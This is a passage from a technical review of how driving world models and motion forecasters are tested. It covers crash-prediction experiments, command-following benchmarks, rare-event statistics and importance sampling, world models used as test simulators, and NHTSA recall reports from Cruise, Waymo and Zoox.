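The crash test has other weaknesses. Its scenes come from the same collection as the training accidents, so a model could have learned to associate that footage with crashes. The routine MM-AU clips partly address this concern, because such a model would have generated far more than four collisions in 50 clips. People labelled the outcomes by hand, although they did not know which model had made each video. Each model generated only one video per scene.

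The commanded path may also have revealed the crash to the model. Each clip lasts about four seconds, so when a clip started half a second before impact, its path included more than three seconds after the impact. A path that ends in a sudden stop is a strong hint of a crash for a model trained on thousands of accidents. The routine clips can't rule this out because their paths contain no crashes.

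### Choosing between two paths

The researchers' decision tests don't have that problem, because the paths are proposals, not records of a crash. For each path, the world model generates one future. Software then detects the road users in the video and estimates their distance from the car. If one comes within half a metre $t$ seconds into the four-second future, the path's score is multiplied by $0.5 \times t/4$, so coming that close after one second removes seven-eighths of the score. The rest of the score rewards safe gaps, progress and comfort, with the same weights as NAVSIM.

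The first test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners proposed a good path, scoring above 0.9 on NAVSIM's measure, and the other proposed a bad one, scoring below 0.2. Choosing between the paths with the neutral world model gave an average score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. These averages imply that the neutral world model chose correctly in about four scenes out of five and Vista in about three out of five, while random choice would be correct in half.

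That is useful, but about one choice in five is still wrong, even when the two paths have very different scores. Some of these errors may not be failures to foresee crashes, because the scoring rule doesn't account for leaving the road, which also reduces a NAVSIM score to zero. The other drivers in NAVSIM also couldn't react to either path.

The other test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials, a human driver approached at about 2 to 4 metres per second while someone pulled the dummy across the road, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. The models had to choose between driving on and braking at ten moments picked from each trial.

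| Correct choices | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy starts to cross (30 moments) | 100% | 90% |
| While the driver is braking for it (30 moments) | 30% | 100% |

Vista's results are close to those of a rule that always drives on. The new model made three mistakes, all by selecting braking too early, at the last moment before the dummy started to cross. It had no training data from the van, so its results are encouraging evidence of transfer. But moments from the same trial resemble each other, so the effective sample size is closer to six than to 60.

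Neither test gave the model more than two options, so we can't tell how it would handle the hundreds of paths a planner may compare. The van also never drove on the model's choices. Generating one clip takes 23 seconds, and a car at 15 metres per second would travel almost 350 metres in that time.

Models can learn about failure from simulation as well as from accident videos. Qu and colleagues stage failures in simulation, using partly trained drivers and scripted disturbances to the car's own actions. An expert policy labels every moment with what the car should have done. This also helps with the causal problem. Careful drivers swerve mostly when there is room, so their swerves are poor evidence of what swerving leads to when there isn't. Scripted swerves happen whether or not they are safe, so a model can learn from both cases.

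In CARLA, the planner completed an average of 95% of each route, the most of any method compared. It received an overhead view taken directly from the simulator, so it faced no perception errors. It also learned how other drivers react from the simulator's traffic, so what it learned is only as realistic as that traffic.

### Does the video follow the commanded path?

A world model can't show the result of an action if the ego vehicle in its video does something else. *ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models follow commands, using 2,286 pairs of a short nuScenes clip and a commanded path, such as a left curve or a gradual stop. A separate network, which recognised manoeuvres in real video with 94% accuracy, classified what the ego vehicle did in each generated video. Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 31% of cases, and the researchers' own model,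 Terra, in 44%. Vista often drove nearly straight when told to curve.

They also found that when they told the ego vehicle to stop behind another car, the car in front stopped too. The model had learned cause and effect backwards, as GAIA-2 had with its traffic light. This error is dangerous for a planner, because a model that makes the car ahead copy the ego vehicle's speed will rarely predict a collision with it.

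Newer models follow commands much better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReactDrive*, edited the ego car's path in 100 nuPlan scenes to create lane changes, acceleration, braking and stops. Over 4.8 seconds, the car strayed from the commanded path by an average of 18.6 metres in Vista's videos, 8.4 in Epona's, 2.8 in those from Nvidia's Cosmos 3 and 2.2 in those from their own model, ReactDrive. Vista most often avoided a crash by leaving the path, so newer models might foresee more crashes even without accident training, but the Wisconsin study did not test any of them.

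Tests that use the recorded path as the command are easier to pass. *Action Forcing* (2026) warns that a model can seem to follow a command when it is only continuing the recording, and it uses reversed commands as a stricter test. In *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a model from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST had an average path error of 3.4 metres on nuScenes when it received the driver's real path. With no path, the best of three attempts was off by 3.9 metres. A single attempt would do worse, but the model could evidently predict much of what the driver did without the command.

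*MiraBench* (2026) used over 16,000 human judgments to evaluate 12 versions of world models for robots. Visual quality was a poor guide to whether a model followed commands, and larger models weren't reliably better. Most also predicted success too often for actions that should fail, so this bias isn't limited to driving.

### Do other drivers react?

BirdDreams tries to improve reactions by generating a front-camera video together with a video of a simple overhead map, about 69 metres across, that shows vehicles as coloured boxes. In the camera view, cars hide one another and a distant car's movement covers only a few pixels, whereas a metre on the map is the same length everywhere. The two halves of the network exchange information throughout, so the camera video can draw on the motion in the map.

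The map also helps the model follow a path. Before the model generates each new stretch of video, software shifts and rotates the latest map to show how the scene would look from each point on the commanded path if nothing else moved. The network then predicts how the other vehicles will move. On Nvidia's own driving data, the average path error was 3.8 metres, compared with 5.9 metres for a related model that generates only camera video.

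Seo and colleagues then gave the model ego paths that nobody had driven. In one example, the ego vehicle cuts into a lane and the car behind slows down. In another, it drives on at a junction and a crossing car stops. The same scene and path can end with or without a crash depending on the random seed, and a planner needs both outcomes if both are possible.

Twenty-five people compared videos from BirdDreams and the related camera-only model, both of which received the road layout. They found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams' video in 57% of 375 comparisons and in the other model's video in 24%. They then marked what was wrong with the video they had rejected.

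| Fault marked, as a share of all 375 comparisons | BirdDreams | Camera-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as sliding or vanishing | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving, such as going against traffic | 6% | 24% |
| No suitable reaction to another vehicle | 11% | 19% |

Most of the improvement is in how vehicles move. Reactions improved least, and when people rejected a BirdDreams video, their most common complaint was a missing reaction.

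One part of ReactDrive's network uses recent frames and the proposed ego path to predict how each nearby road user will move in reaction, and another part generates matching video. In 623 comparisons with five other models, people preferred ReactDrive's reactions 96% of the time. They also preferred its picture quality 92% of the time, so it is hard to know how much the clearer images influenced their judgment of the reactions.

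For a given scene and ego path, ReactDrive always predicts the same response. If an oncoming driver has a 60% chance of yielding, the model can't represent both outcomes, though the details of its video may vary. It also learns these responses from recordings, so it still has the causal problem with careful drivers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues count a low rate of generated collisions as a strength. On nuPlan, their software flagged possible collisions in 0.09% of ReactDrive's frames and 0.53% of Cosmos 3's. Given the Wisconsin results, a low rate could equally be a weakness, because an accurate model should sometimes show a crash when an edited path sends the ego vehicle into an occupied lane. The rate would be informative only if the researchers knew how many of the edited paths should end in a collision.

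Human judges can tell whether a reaction looks plausible, but not whether it happens as often as it should. If generated drivers yield in 90% of samples and real drivers yield only 50% of the time, every video may look plausible, but a planner that relies on them will push into gaps that don't open. If generated drivers yield too rarely, the car will wait unnecessarily at the left turn.

### Braking for crashes that won't happen

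A model that predicted a crash in every scene would have scored 100% on the Wisconsin crash test, but a car that relied on it could never drive anywhere. The neutral world model is far from that extreme, but its three early braking choices and 8% rate of false collisions are errors in that direction. Even at a 1% rate, a car making consecutive four-second forecasts would predict a false crash about every seven minutes.

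The training mix makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose a certain scene is 20 times as common just before a crash as in routine driving. In a training set where 41% of examples are crashes, 93% of such scenes end in a crash. If only one in 10,000 four-second stretches of real driving ends in a crash, only 0.2% of such scenes do. Engineers could correct a predicted probability for this label shift, but a video model doesn't output one. They would first have to estimate it from many samples, at 23 seconds each.

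Because of the scoring rule, one wrongly generated pedestrian can bias the whole comparison of candidate paths towards braking. Before comparing the paths, the model generates a video of a future in which the car keeps going. If another road user comes within a metre in that video, the rule rewards slower driving instead of progress.

Qu and colleagues report that their collision predictor gave no false alarms on recorded driving. They also trained it so that braking harder never raises the predicted risk. This prevents one kind of absurd forecast, but it also stops the predictor from warning that a lorry close behind would hit the car if it braked suddenly.

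Near misses, such as a cyclist wobbling towards the car and then straightening up, are the cases most likely to cause needless braking. The Wisconsin routine clips contain few of them, because they come from ordinary driving and from the period before each accident began to develop. A harder test would pair each crash with a near miss that looked the same half a second earlier, and check whether the model predicts a crash more often for the scenes that ended in a crash.

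## How can a forecasting system be tested against events too rare to observe?

Developers can use recorded crashes to test whether a model recognises danger, but not to estimate how often a car will crash in ordinary traffic. Serious crashes are so rare that developers can hardly measure their rate by driving either.

If serious crashes happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. After $n$ miles without a crash, a company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. To show a rate below one per 100 million miles, it needs 300 million miles without a crash. If one crash occurs along the way, it needs about 470 million.

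*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this argument standard in the field. It compared a self-driving fleet with human drivers in the United States in 2013.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show that a car is no worse | Miles needed to show that a car is better, if it is truly 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
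| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column shows how many miles the developer would need to drive for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But self-driving software changes often. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks collects only 30 million miles per release. If there are no crashes in those miles, that shows a crash rate below 10 per 100 million miles. Miles from earlier releases still count, but only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one in dangerous situations. An update that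 improves forecasts of cyclists might make forecasts of lorries worse, which miles driven before the update can't reveal.

Another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread describes research on how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence developers already had. If engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it is 2, they can be 98% sure of the lower rate after 100 million miles without a death. If they had started at 50%, they would have reached only 86%. The starting figure matters a great deal, and much of the evidence for it has to come from simulation.

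### Making rare crashes common

Plain simulation, like driving, rarely produces a crash. If a crash happens in one run out of a million, engineers need about 100 million runs to estimate its probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

Importance sampling gets round this by making dangerous behaviour common in the test and then giving each resulting crash less weight. Let $x$ be everything the simulated road users do in one run. $P(x)$ is its probability in natural traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated crash probability is

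$$P(A) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_A(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

At the left turn, an oncoming driver might run a red light in one of every 500,000 approaches, and the ego vehicle might crash in half of those cases, so the crash probability is one in a million. In the test, engineers make the driver run the light in half of all trials. They weight each of those trials by the real probability of running the light divided by the test probability, which is 0.000002 / 0.5, or 0.000004. If about 75 of 300 trials end in a crash, the estimated crash probability is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. The standard error is 10% of the estimate. Getting the same standard error with the driver running the light at the real rate would take 100 million trials.

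The method works only if every kind of crash that can happen in natural traffic can also happen in the test. For example, if no simulated pedestrian ever steps out from behind a van, weighting the results cannot account for crashes of that kind.

Long drives with many road users are harder to test this way, because each altered decision multiplies the weight of the run by another factor. If a test doubles the probability of 30 separate manoeuvres, a run that contains them all has a weight of about one billionth. A few runs with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by altering only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They trained a network to set the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous move. To help the network learn,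 they discarded the uneventful parts of the training data, which in one experiment made up 99% of all time steps.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the test car crashed about once in six million runs. Plain simulation needed 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, while the new method needed about 91,000. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

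### A precise answer about the wrong traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as those from their simulation of natural traffic. This definition doesn't account for differences between the simulation and a real road.

If real drivers at the left turn run the light ten times as often as the simulated ones, the true crash probability is one in 100,000. Importance sampling will still give one in a million, and more runs will only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. The estimate will also be too low if simulated drivers who run the light always brake at the last moment while real ones are looking at their phones.

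A simulator's traffic model also forecasts other road users' behaviour, so it can have the same faults as the forecaster in the car. The traffic model needs to be the better forecaster in dangerous situations.

A University of Michigan-led group that includes Feng has since tried to tie simulated traffic to real crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) requires a simulator to match both everyday driving and real crash frequencies. Driving logs contain almost no crashes, so the researchers add human error to the simulation. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust how often each kind of error occurs, by at most a factor of two per round, until the simulated mix of crashes resembles the real one. They assume that doubling an error's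 frequency doubles the crashes it causes, though they acknowledge this is true only for small changes.

In Part II, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The method tunes the simulator to crash statistics, so this match, though reassuring, is weaker evidence than correctly predicting crashes left out of the tuning would be. The records also describe people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a self-driving car.

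The open-source stack Autoware.Universe, which failed the left-turn assessment, crashed about three times per 1,000 simulated miles, 1,000 times the human rate. The ratio depends on which human crash rate is used, and would be about 1,600 with the US average of about 1.9 crashes per million miles that Feng, Sun and colleagues quote.

Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a car that crashes this often, since plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The method is meant for harder cases, such as telling a car that crashes twice per million miles from one that crashes four times. In such cases, a modest error in the traffic model could reverse the result. But the test is already useful for finding faults. It revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the problem.

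The Michigan group also tests driving skills separately, which avoids having to know how often each situation occurs. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. When a system passes, the group calculates a confidence level from how much of the range of possible situations the test cases cover. But in its example of vehicles cutting in, Part I assumes that no hidden failures lie close to a case the car has passed. The confidence level depends on this assumption, but the test doesn't check it, and a neural network can respond very differently to two similar scenes.

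### World models as test simulators

Driving world models can generate what a car's sensors would record, which lets developers test perception, prediction and planning together. In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. Waymo's model generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it through the ego vehicle's actions, the scene layout or a written description. It can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

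Waymo showed simulated scenes with a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a lorry facing the wrong way. In one simulation, its driving software evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. These scenes show that the model can produce unusual situations on request. Waymo also says they create a more rigorous safety benchmark, but the announcement contains no measurements of how closely simulated results match those on the road.

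Such scenes don't provide a crash rate either. To weight an elephant test correctly, engineers would need to know how often a car meets an elephant and how likely the animal is to behave as it does in the simulation. They could estimate the frequency of some hazards from other records, but the model would still have to simulate the behaviour accurately.

Wayve's GAIA-3, announced in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much training data as GAIA-2. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that early studies found simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results. EVMagz attributes the finding to early internal tests and says only that the results align "more closely" with real driving, which could describe an improvement on a poor match. Neither report gives a correlation, the number of tests or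 the driving measures compared.

James also reports that GAIA-3 cut Wayve's rejection rate for synthetic tests by a factor of five. That could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. A test can also look good enough to keep but predict the wrong outcome. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to find out whether models like GAIA-3 are valid for evaluating safety.

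In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi tested six versions of a driving model in simulation and in real vehicles. The rankings of the versions matched for hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in absolute value. With only six versions, the true correlations could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.99. Xiaomi presents these two measures as examples, so others may have matched less well.

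A correct ranking is also easier to achieve than a correct crash rate. A simulator that reports half the true crash rate for every model still ranks the models correctly. Xiaomi's results are therefore some evidence that its simulator can help choose between software versions, but not that it can show that any version is safe. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes another company's driving simulator, reports only that internal road testers noticed improvements in a policy trained with it.

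To measure crash rates, a simulator must make mistakes much less often than the crashes it is counting occur. The video model Vista missed about nine in ten recorded crashes, and errors like that could make an estimated crash rate ten times too low. False crashes can distort the estimate far more. At 30 mph, even a 1% rate of false collisions, or about one every seven minutes, would be 100,000 times the human crash rate in Michigan.

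*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for a world model used as a test.

| Level | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable |
| L1 | Different actions lead to different futures |
| L2 | The model's reactions are valid within stated conditions and a stated time span, and it refuses to judge anything outside them |
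| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the driving software |
| L4 | Good results in simulation go with good results in reality, within the stated conditions |

When Oefinger and colleagues compared Vista with Epona, the model that generated better-looking video followed commands less well. They also acknowledge that no general methods yet exist for L2, the level at which a model rejects scenes unlike its training data. Such a model would reject many of the rare events that developers most want to simulate. Pretraining on general video widens the range of scenes a model can generate, but it doesn't supply the sensor data needed to check them, such as lidar recordings of tornadoes.

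### When the driver and the simulator share a blind spot

A simulator and the driving software it tests may be trained on data from the same cars, and they may also share a base model. A hazard missing from both will then go unnoticed in testing.

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the example of a world model that underestimates skidding in rain. A car trained in that model may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well if developers test it in the same model. Xiaomi uses its world model for both training and testing. Russell and colleagues explain that GAIA-2 can generate scenes from a driving model's internal features. A simulator that works this way may have some of the same gaps as the driving model.

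Waymo's driver, simulator and critic share one foundation model. But the Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, so the simulator may overlap less with the other two in the images it generates than in how its simulated road users behave. Waymo has not published enough to measure either overlap.

Some tests are still useful when the simulator and the driving software share a base model. An engineer can place a cyclist behind a parked van by hand, even if the model would never generate one there unprompted. But the engineer has to think of the hazard first. The model also determines how the cyclist moves and what the sensors record, and it may generate only the kinds of cyclist that the driving software recognises easily.

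Tests can be based on hazards from real crashes rather than ones generated by a model. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should make the start of a dangerous situation more realistic. But once the tested car brakes or swerves differently from the car in the record, a model still has to predict how everyone else reacts.

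Records of human crashes may also be unrepresentative of self-driving car crashes. Part I of the Michigan study cites research in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that finding holds, a collection of typical human crashes, such as those involving drunk or speeding drivers, will miss many of the ordinary situations where self-driving cars fail.

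### Checking the simulator against the road

Real outcomes that developers kept out of training are a better check. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) works through an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.3%). The simulator fails because the real rate could plausibly be more than two percentage points higher than the simulated one. After the developers improve it, the simulated count rises to 58 and the simulator passes. However, if they use the same 500 road scenarios for every comparison, they may only be adjusting the simulator to fit those scenarios, so a fresh set would be a fairer test.

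Engineers can also use real tests to correct a simulator's estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots by running some situations both in reality and in simulation. If $f$ is the simulated result and $y$ the real one, the corrected estimate from $N$ simulated runs and $n$ pairs is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

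Suppose a robot fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired tests, it fails 8 times in reality and 5 times in simulation, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 2% gives an estimated real failure rate of 3.5%.

This works well for failures that happen once every few dozen attempts. With a crash probability of one in a million, 200 pairs will almost certainly include no real crash. If they include no simulated crash either, the correction is zero, even if the simulator is wrong by a factor of ten. Other methods assume a maximum gap between simulation and reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) explains that one such method is valid only if its assumed gaps are correct, and that assuming larger gaps weakens what it can certify.

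Developers can check a simulator against near misses and hard braking, which are common enough to count, but they must extrapolate from those to serious crashes. A simulator might reproduce near misses accurately and still be wrong about how often they turn into crashes, because that depends on what each driver does in the last second.

An independent simulator would be less likely to share the developer's mistakes. If two simulators each miss 10% of hazards, both miss only 1% when their misses are unrelated, but 10% when they miss the same ones. Simulators with different owners can still miss the same hazards. The Michigan group can test a car without access to its software, but it based its test of vehicles cutting in on 11,701 examples from Argoverse 2, a dataset that many forecasting models are also trained on.

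Outsiders may also lack the information to build a good test. Zhang, Wald and colleagues point out that the most useful simulator for a vehicle is often the manufacturer's own, because it depends on private details of the sensors and known failures. A public agency that relies on that simulator may be unable to tell a reliable vehicle from one that does well only under the conditions the manufacturer chose. They want both the people who run a test and those who set its conditions to be independent.

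The brief also finds that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use. Current benchmarks measure things such as visual quality, physical common sense and control of the generated scene, and a model can score highly despite weak physical reasoning. Zhang, Wald and colleagues recommend that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist.

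### What millions of driverless miles show

The largest driverless fleet has now driven far enough to provide direct evidence about injuries, but not yet about deaths. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026).

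The distance is well above the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries, and the improvement is much larger than 20%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If human drivers would have had 200 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had 36, the true reduction would plausibly be between 75% and 87%.

The choice of comparison matters more. It has to allow for differences in roads, times of day and reporting. Waymo also did the analysis itself. Unless the analysis corrects for underreported human crashes, they would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. A human benchmark drawn from more dangerous streets than those Waymo drives on would make it look larger. The total may also combine many software releases, so it describes the fleet's past performance better than that of the newest release.

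At the 2013 US death rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would still be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that it is no worse than human drivers. If its true death rate were 82% below the human rate, it would need roughly 580 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was better.

The injury result is strong evidence that the whole system drives well where Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence that it forecasts well, because a self-driving car has other advantages over people. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes and distraction in 10%. A car could avoid many of these crashes even if it predicted other drivers no better than a sober, attentive person does. Good sensors, quick braking and a cautious planner can also make up for poor forecasts.

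Companies could use the same miles to test forecasting directly. The car's computer makes forecasts as it drives, and seconds later its sensors record what happened. A company could publish how often other cars cut in when the forecast probability was 10%, and do the same for hard braking and near misses, without waiting for a crash.

A company could install a new forecaster in a random half of its fleet and leave everything else unchanged. If hard braking happens once every 1,000 miles, each half would need to drive about 1.5 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. To detect the same reduction in injury crashes that happen once every million miles, each half would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles. The company would also have to check near misses, because a forecaster that fails to predict danger can also reduce hard braking.

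## What have failures on public roads shown, and what do safety rules require?

Fleet crash rates don't show which part of the software failed, but recall reports sometimes do. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company has already installed. Cruise's 2022 report on its left-turn crash and at least three others list a wrong forecast as a cause. The companies write these reports themselves and include no recordings or predicted paths, so outsiders can't check the diagnosis.

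### Cruise and the bus that bent

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

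Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the impact occurred at about 10 mph and injured no one. The car reacted to the predicted path of the bus's front section instead of the actual movement of its rear section, which was in plain view. A constant-velocity forecast for the rear section, updated several times a second, might have made the car brake earlier. This suggests a forecasting failure, although estimating where a hidden object is now is also part of tracking, which belongs to perception.

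Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days. It called the fault exceptionally rare, partly because its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. But the faulty part of the software was first released on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven before then are not evidence of how rare the fault was.

World models are supposed to keep track of objects that pass out of view. Cruise's software did this for the front of the bus, but it went wrong because it relied more on the hidden front section than on the visible rear one. A model trained on many recordings of articulated buses might learn that the two sections slow down together, or it might make the same mistake, but both possibilities are conjecture.

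### Waymo and the pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car approached from behind and struck it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records low relative speeds and no injuries in both collisions.

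Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo has not explained where its software predicted the pickup would go. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction its body pointed. If a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and its body points 15 degrees away from its direction of travel, this kind of forecast is off by about 5 metres to one side after two seconds. That is more than the width of a lane, so the planner could have treated its path as clear.

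The public record suggests that forecasting was at fault here too, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the planner. A car that follows a vehicle for a few seconds can compare its earlier forecasts with how the vehicle actually moved. If the pickup kept moving in an unexpected direction, that was a reason for the planner to leave more room, whatever the latest forecast was.

The second collision shows that every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake about the same object, a risk that is lower with human drivers. The two collisions were not independent, though crash statistics usually assume that crashes are.

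Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected systems by 12 January 2024. A model that forecasts which space will be occupied could have helped, because it can track a moving shape without relying on an assumption about which way that type of vehicle should travel. But nearly every vehicle in its training data would have moved in line with its body, so it could have learned the same wrong assumption.

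### Zoox and the car that stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, was travelling in Las Vegas when a passenger car approached its lane from the side. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a software fault that can occur when the robotaxi is travelling above 40 mph and another vehicle edges out of a driveway, then stops. The software can make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will pull out, and plan a path that relies on that prediction.

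*Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) reproduces the company's statement that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, the other car stopped, and the robotaxi braked hard but too late to prevent contact, with no injuries. The statement describes the other car as approaching "quickly", whereas the recall report describes vehicles that creep forward. A fast approach would make the robotaxi's forecast more reasonable.

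Zoox's report, unlike those from Cruise and Waymo, attributes the failure to an overconfident forecast. Scores such as minFDE ignore the probabilities assigned to predicted trajectories, so a model can score very well despite this kind of error. The planner also contributed to the failure, because it chose a manoeuvre that was safe only if the other car kept going. A contingency planner might have slowed down in a way that left room whether or not the other car did so.

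Speed made the error harder to correct. Under full braking, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 40 mph and 8 metres from 25 mph. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles. Two days later, after simulations indicated the fault occurred only above 40 mph, it resumed driving on slower roads. By 17 April it had installed new software on all 270 affected vehicles.

A forecast that depends on the ego vehicle's plan could have helped here, since the other driver may have stopped because the robotaxi was approaching. MotionLM can make that kind of forecast from tracked boxes, without predicting the whole scene. A world model that generated several futures might have included one in which the other car stopped, but world models can also be overconfident.

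Zoox issued another recall on 29 May 2025, after an electric scooter rider hit one of its robotaxis on 8 May and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but stopped without touching the rider again. According to Carrier Management (2025), the update improved the tracking of people nearby and prevented the vehicle from moving when someone was close. Those changes suggest a problem with perception and planning, and there is no sign that a wrong forecast was the cause.

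### Waymo's flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and drove on.

The car detected the hazard, so its perception system worked at least partly. The report doesn't state whether the software misjudged the depth of the water, which would be a perception error, or judged it correctly and continued anyway, which would be a planning error. Nothing in the report suggests that the software wrongly forecast the motion of another road user.

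Waymo recalled 3,791 systems. As an interim remedy, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In May 2026 it was still developing the final remedy.

This looks like a good case for scene-level prediction, because a list of other vehicles' paths can't represent a flood. A useful world model would predict that the ego vehicle might float or stall if it kept going. However, driving logs contain few examples of cars entering deep water, for the same reason that they contain few crashes. Waymo had shown a simulated flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, two months before the incident. It has not disclosed whether it trained or tested its driving software on such scenes, and the simulation showed a cul-de-sac, not a fast road. Still, a company's cars can handle a hazard badly even if the company can simulate it.

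### Closed freeway lanes, twice

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first would be a perception error and the second a planning error. A wrong forecast of a nearby car could have made a hazard seem worse than it was, but the report contains no evidence of that.

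The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

The problem recurred, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. In a separate incident that week, a car appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic.

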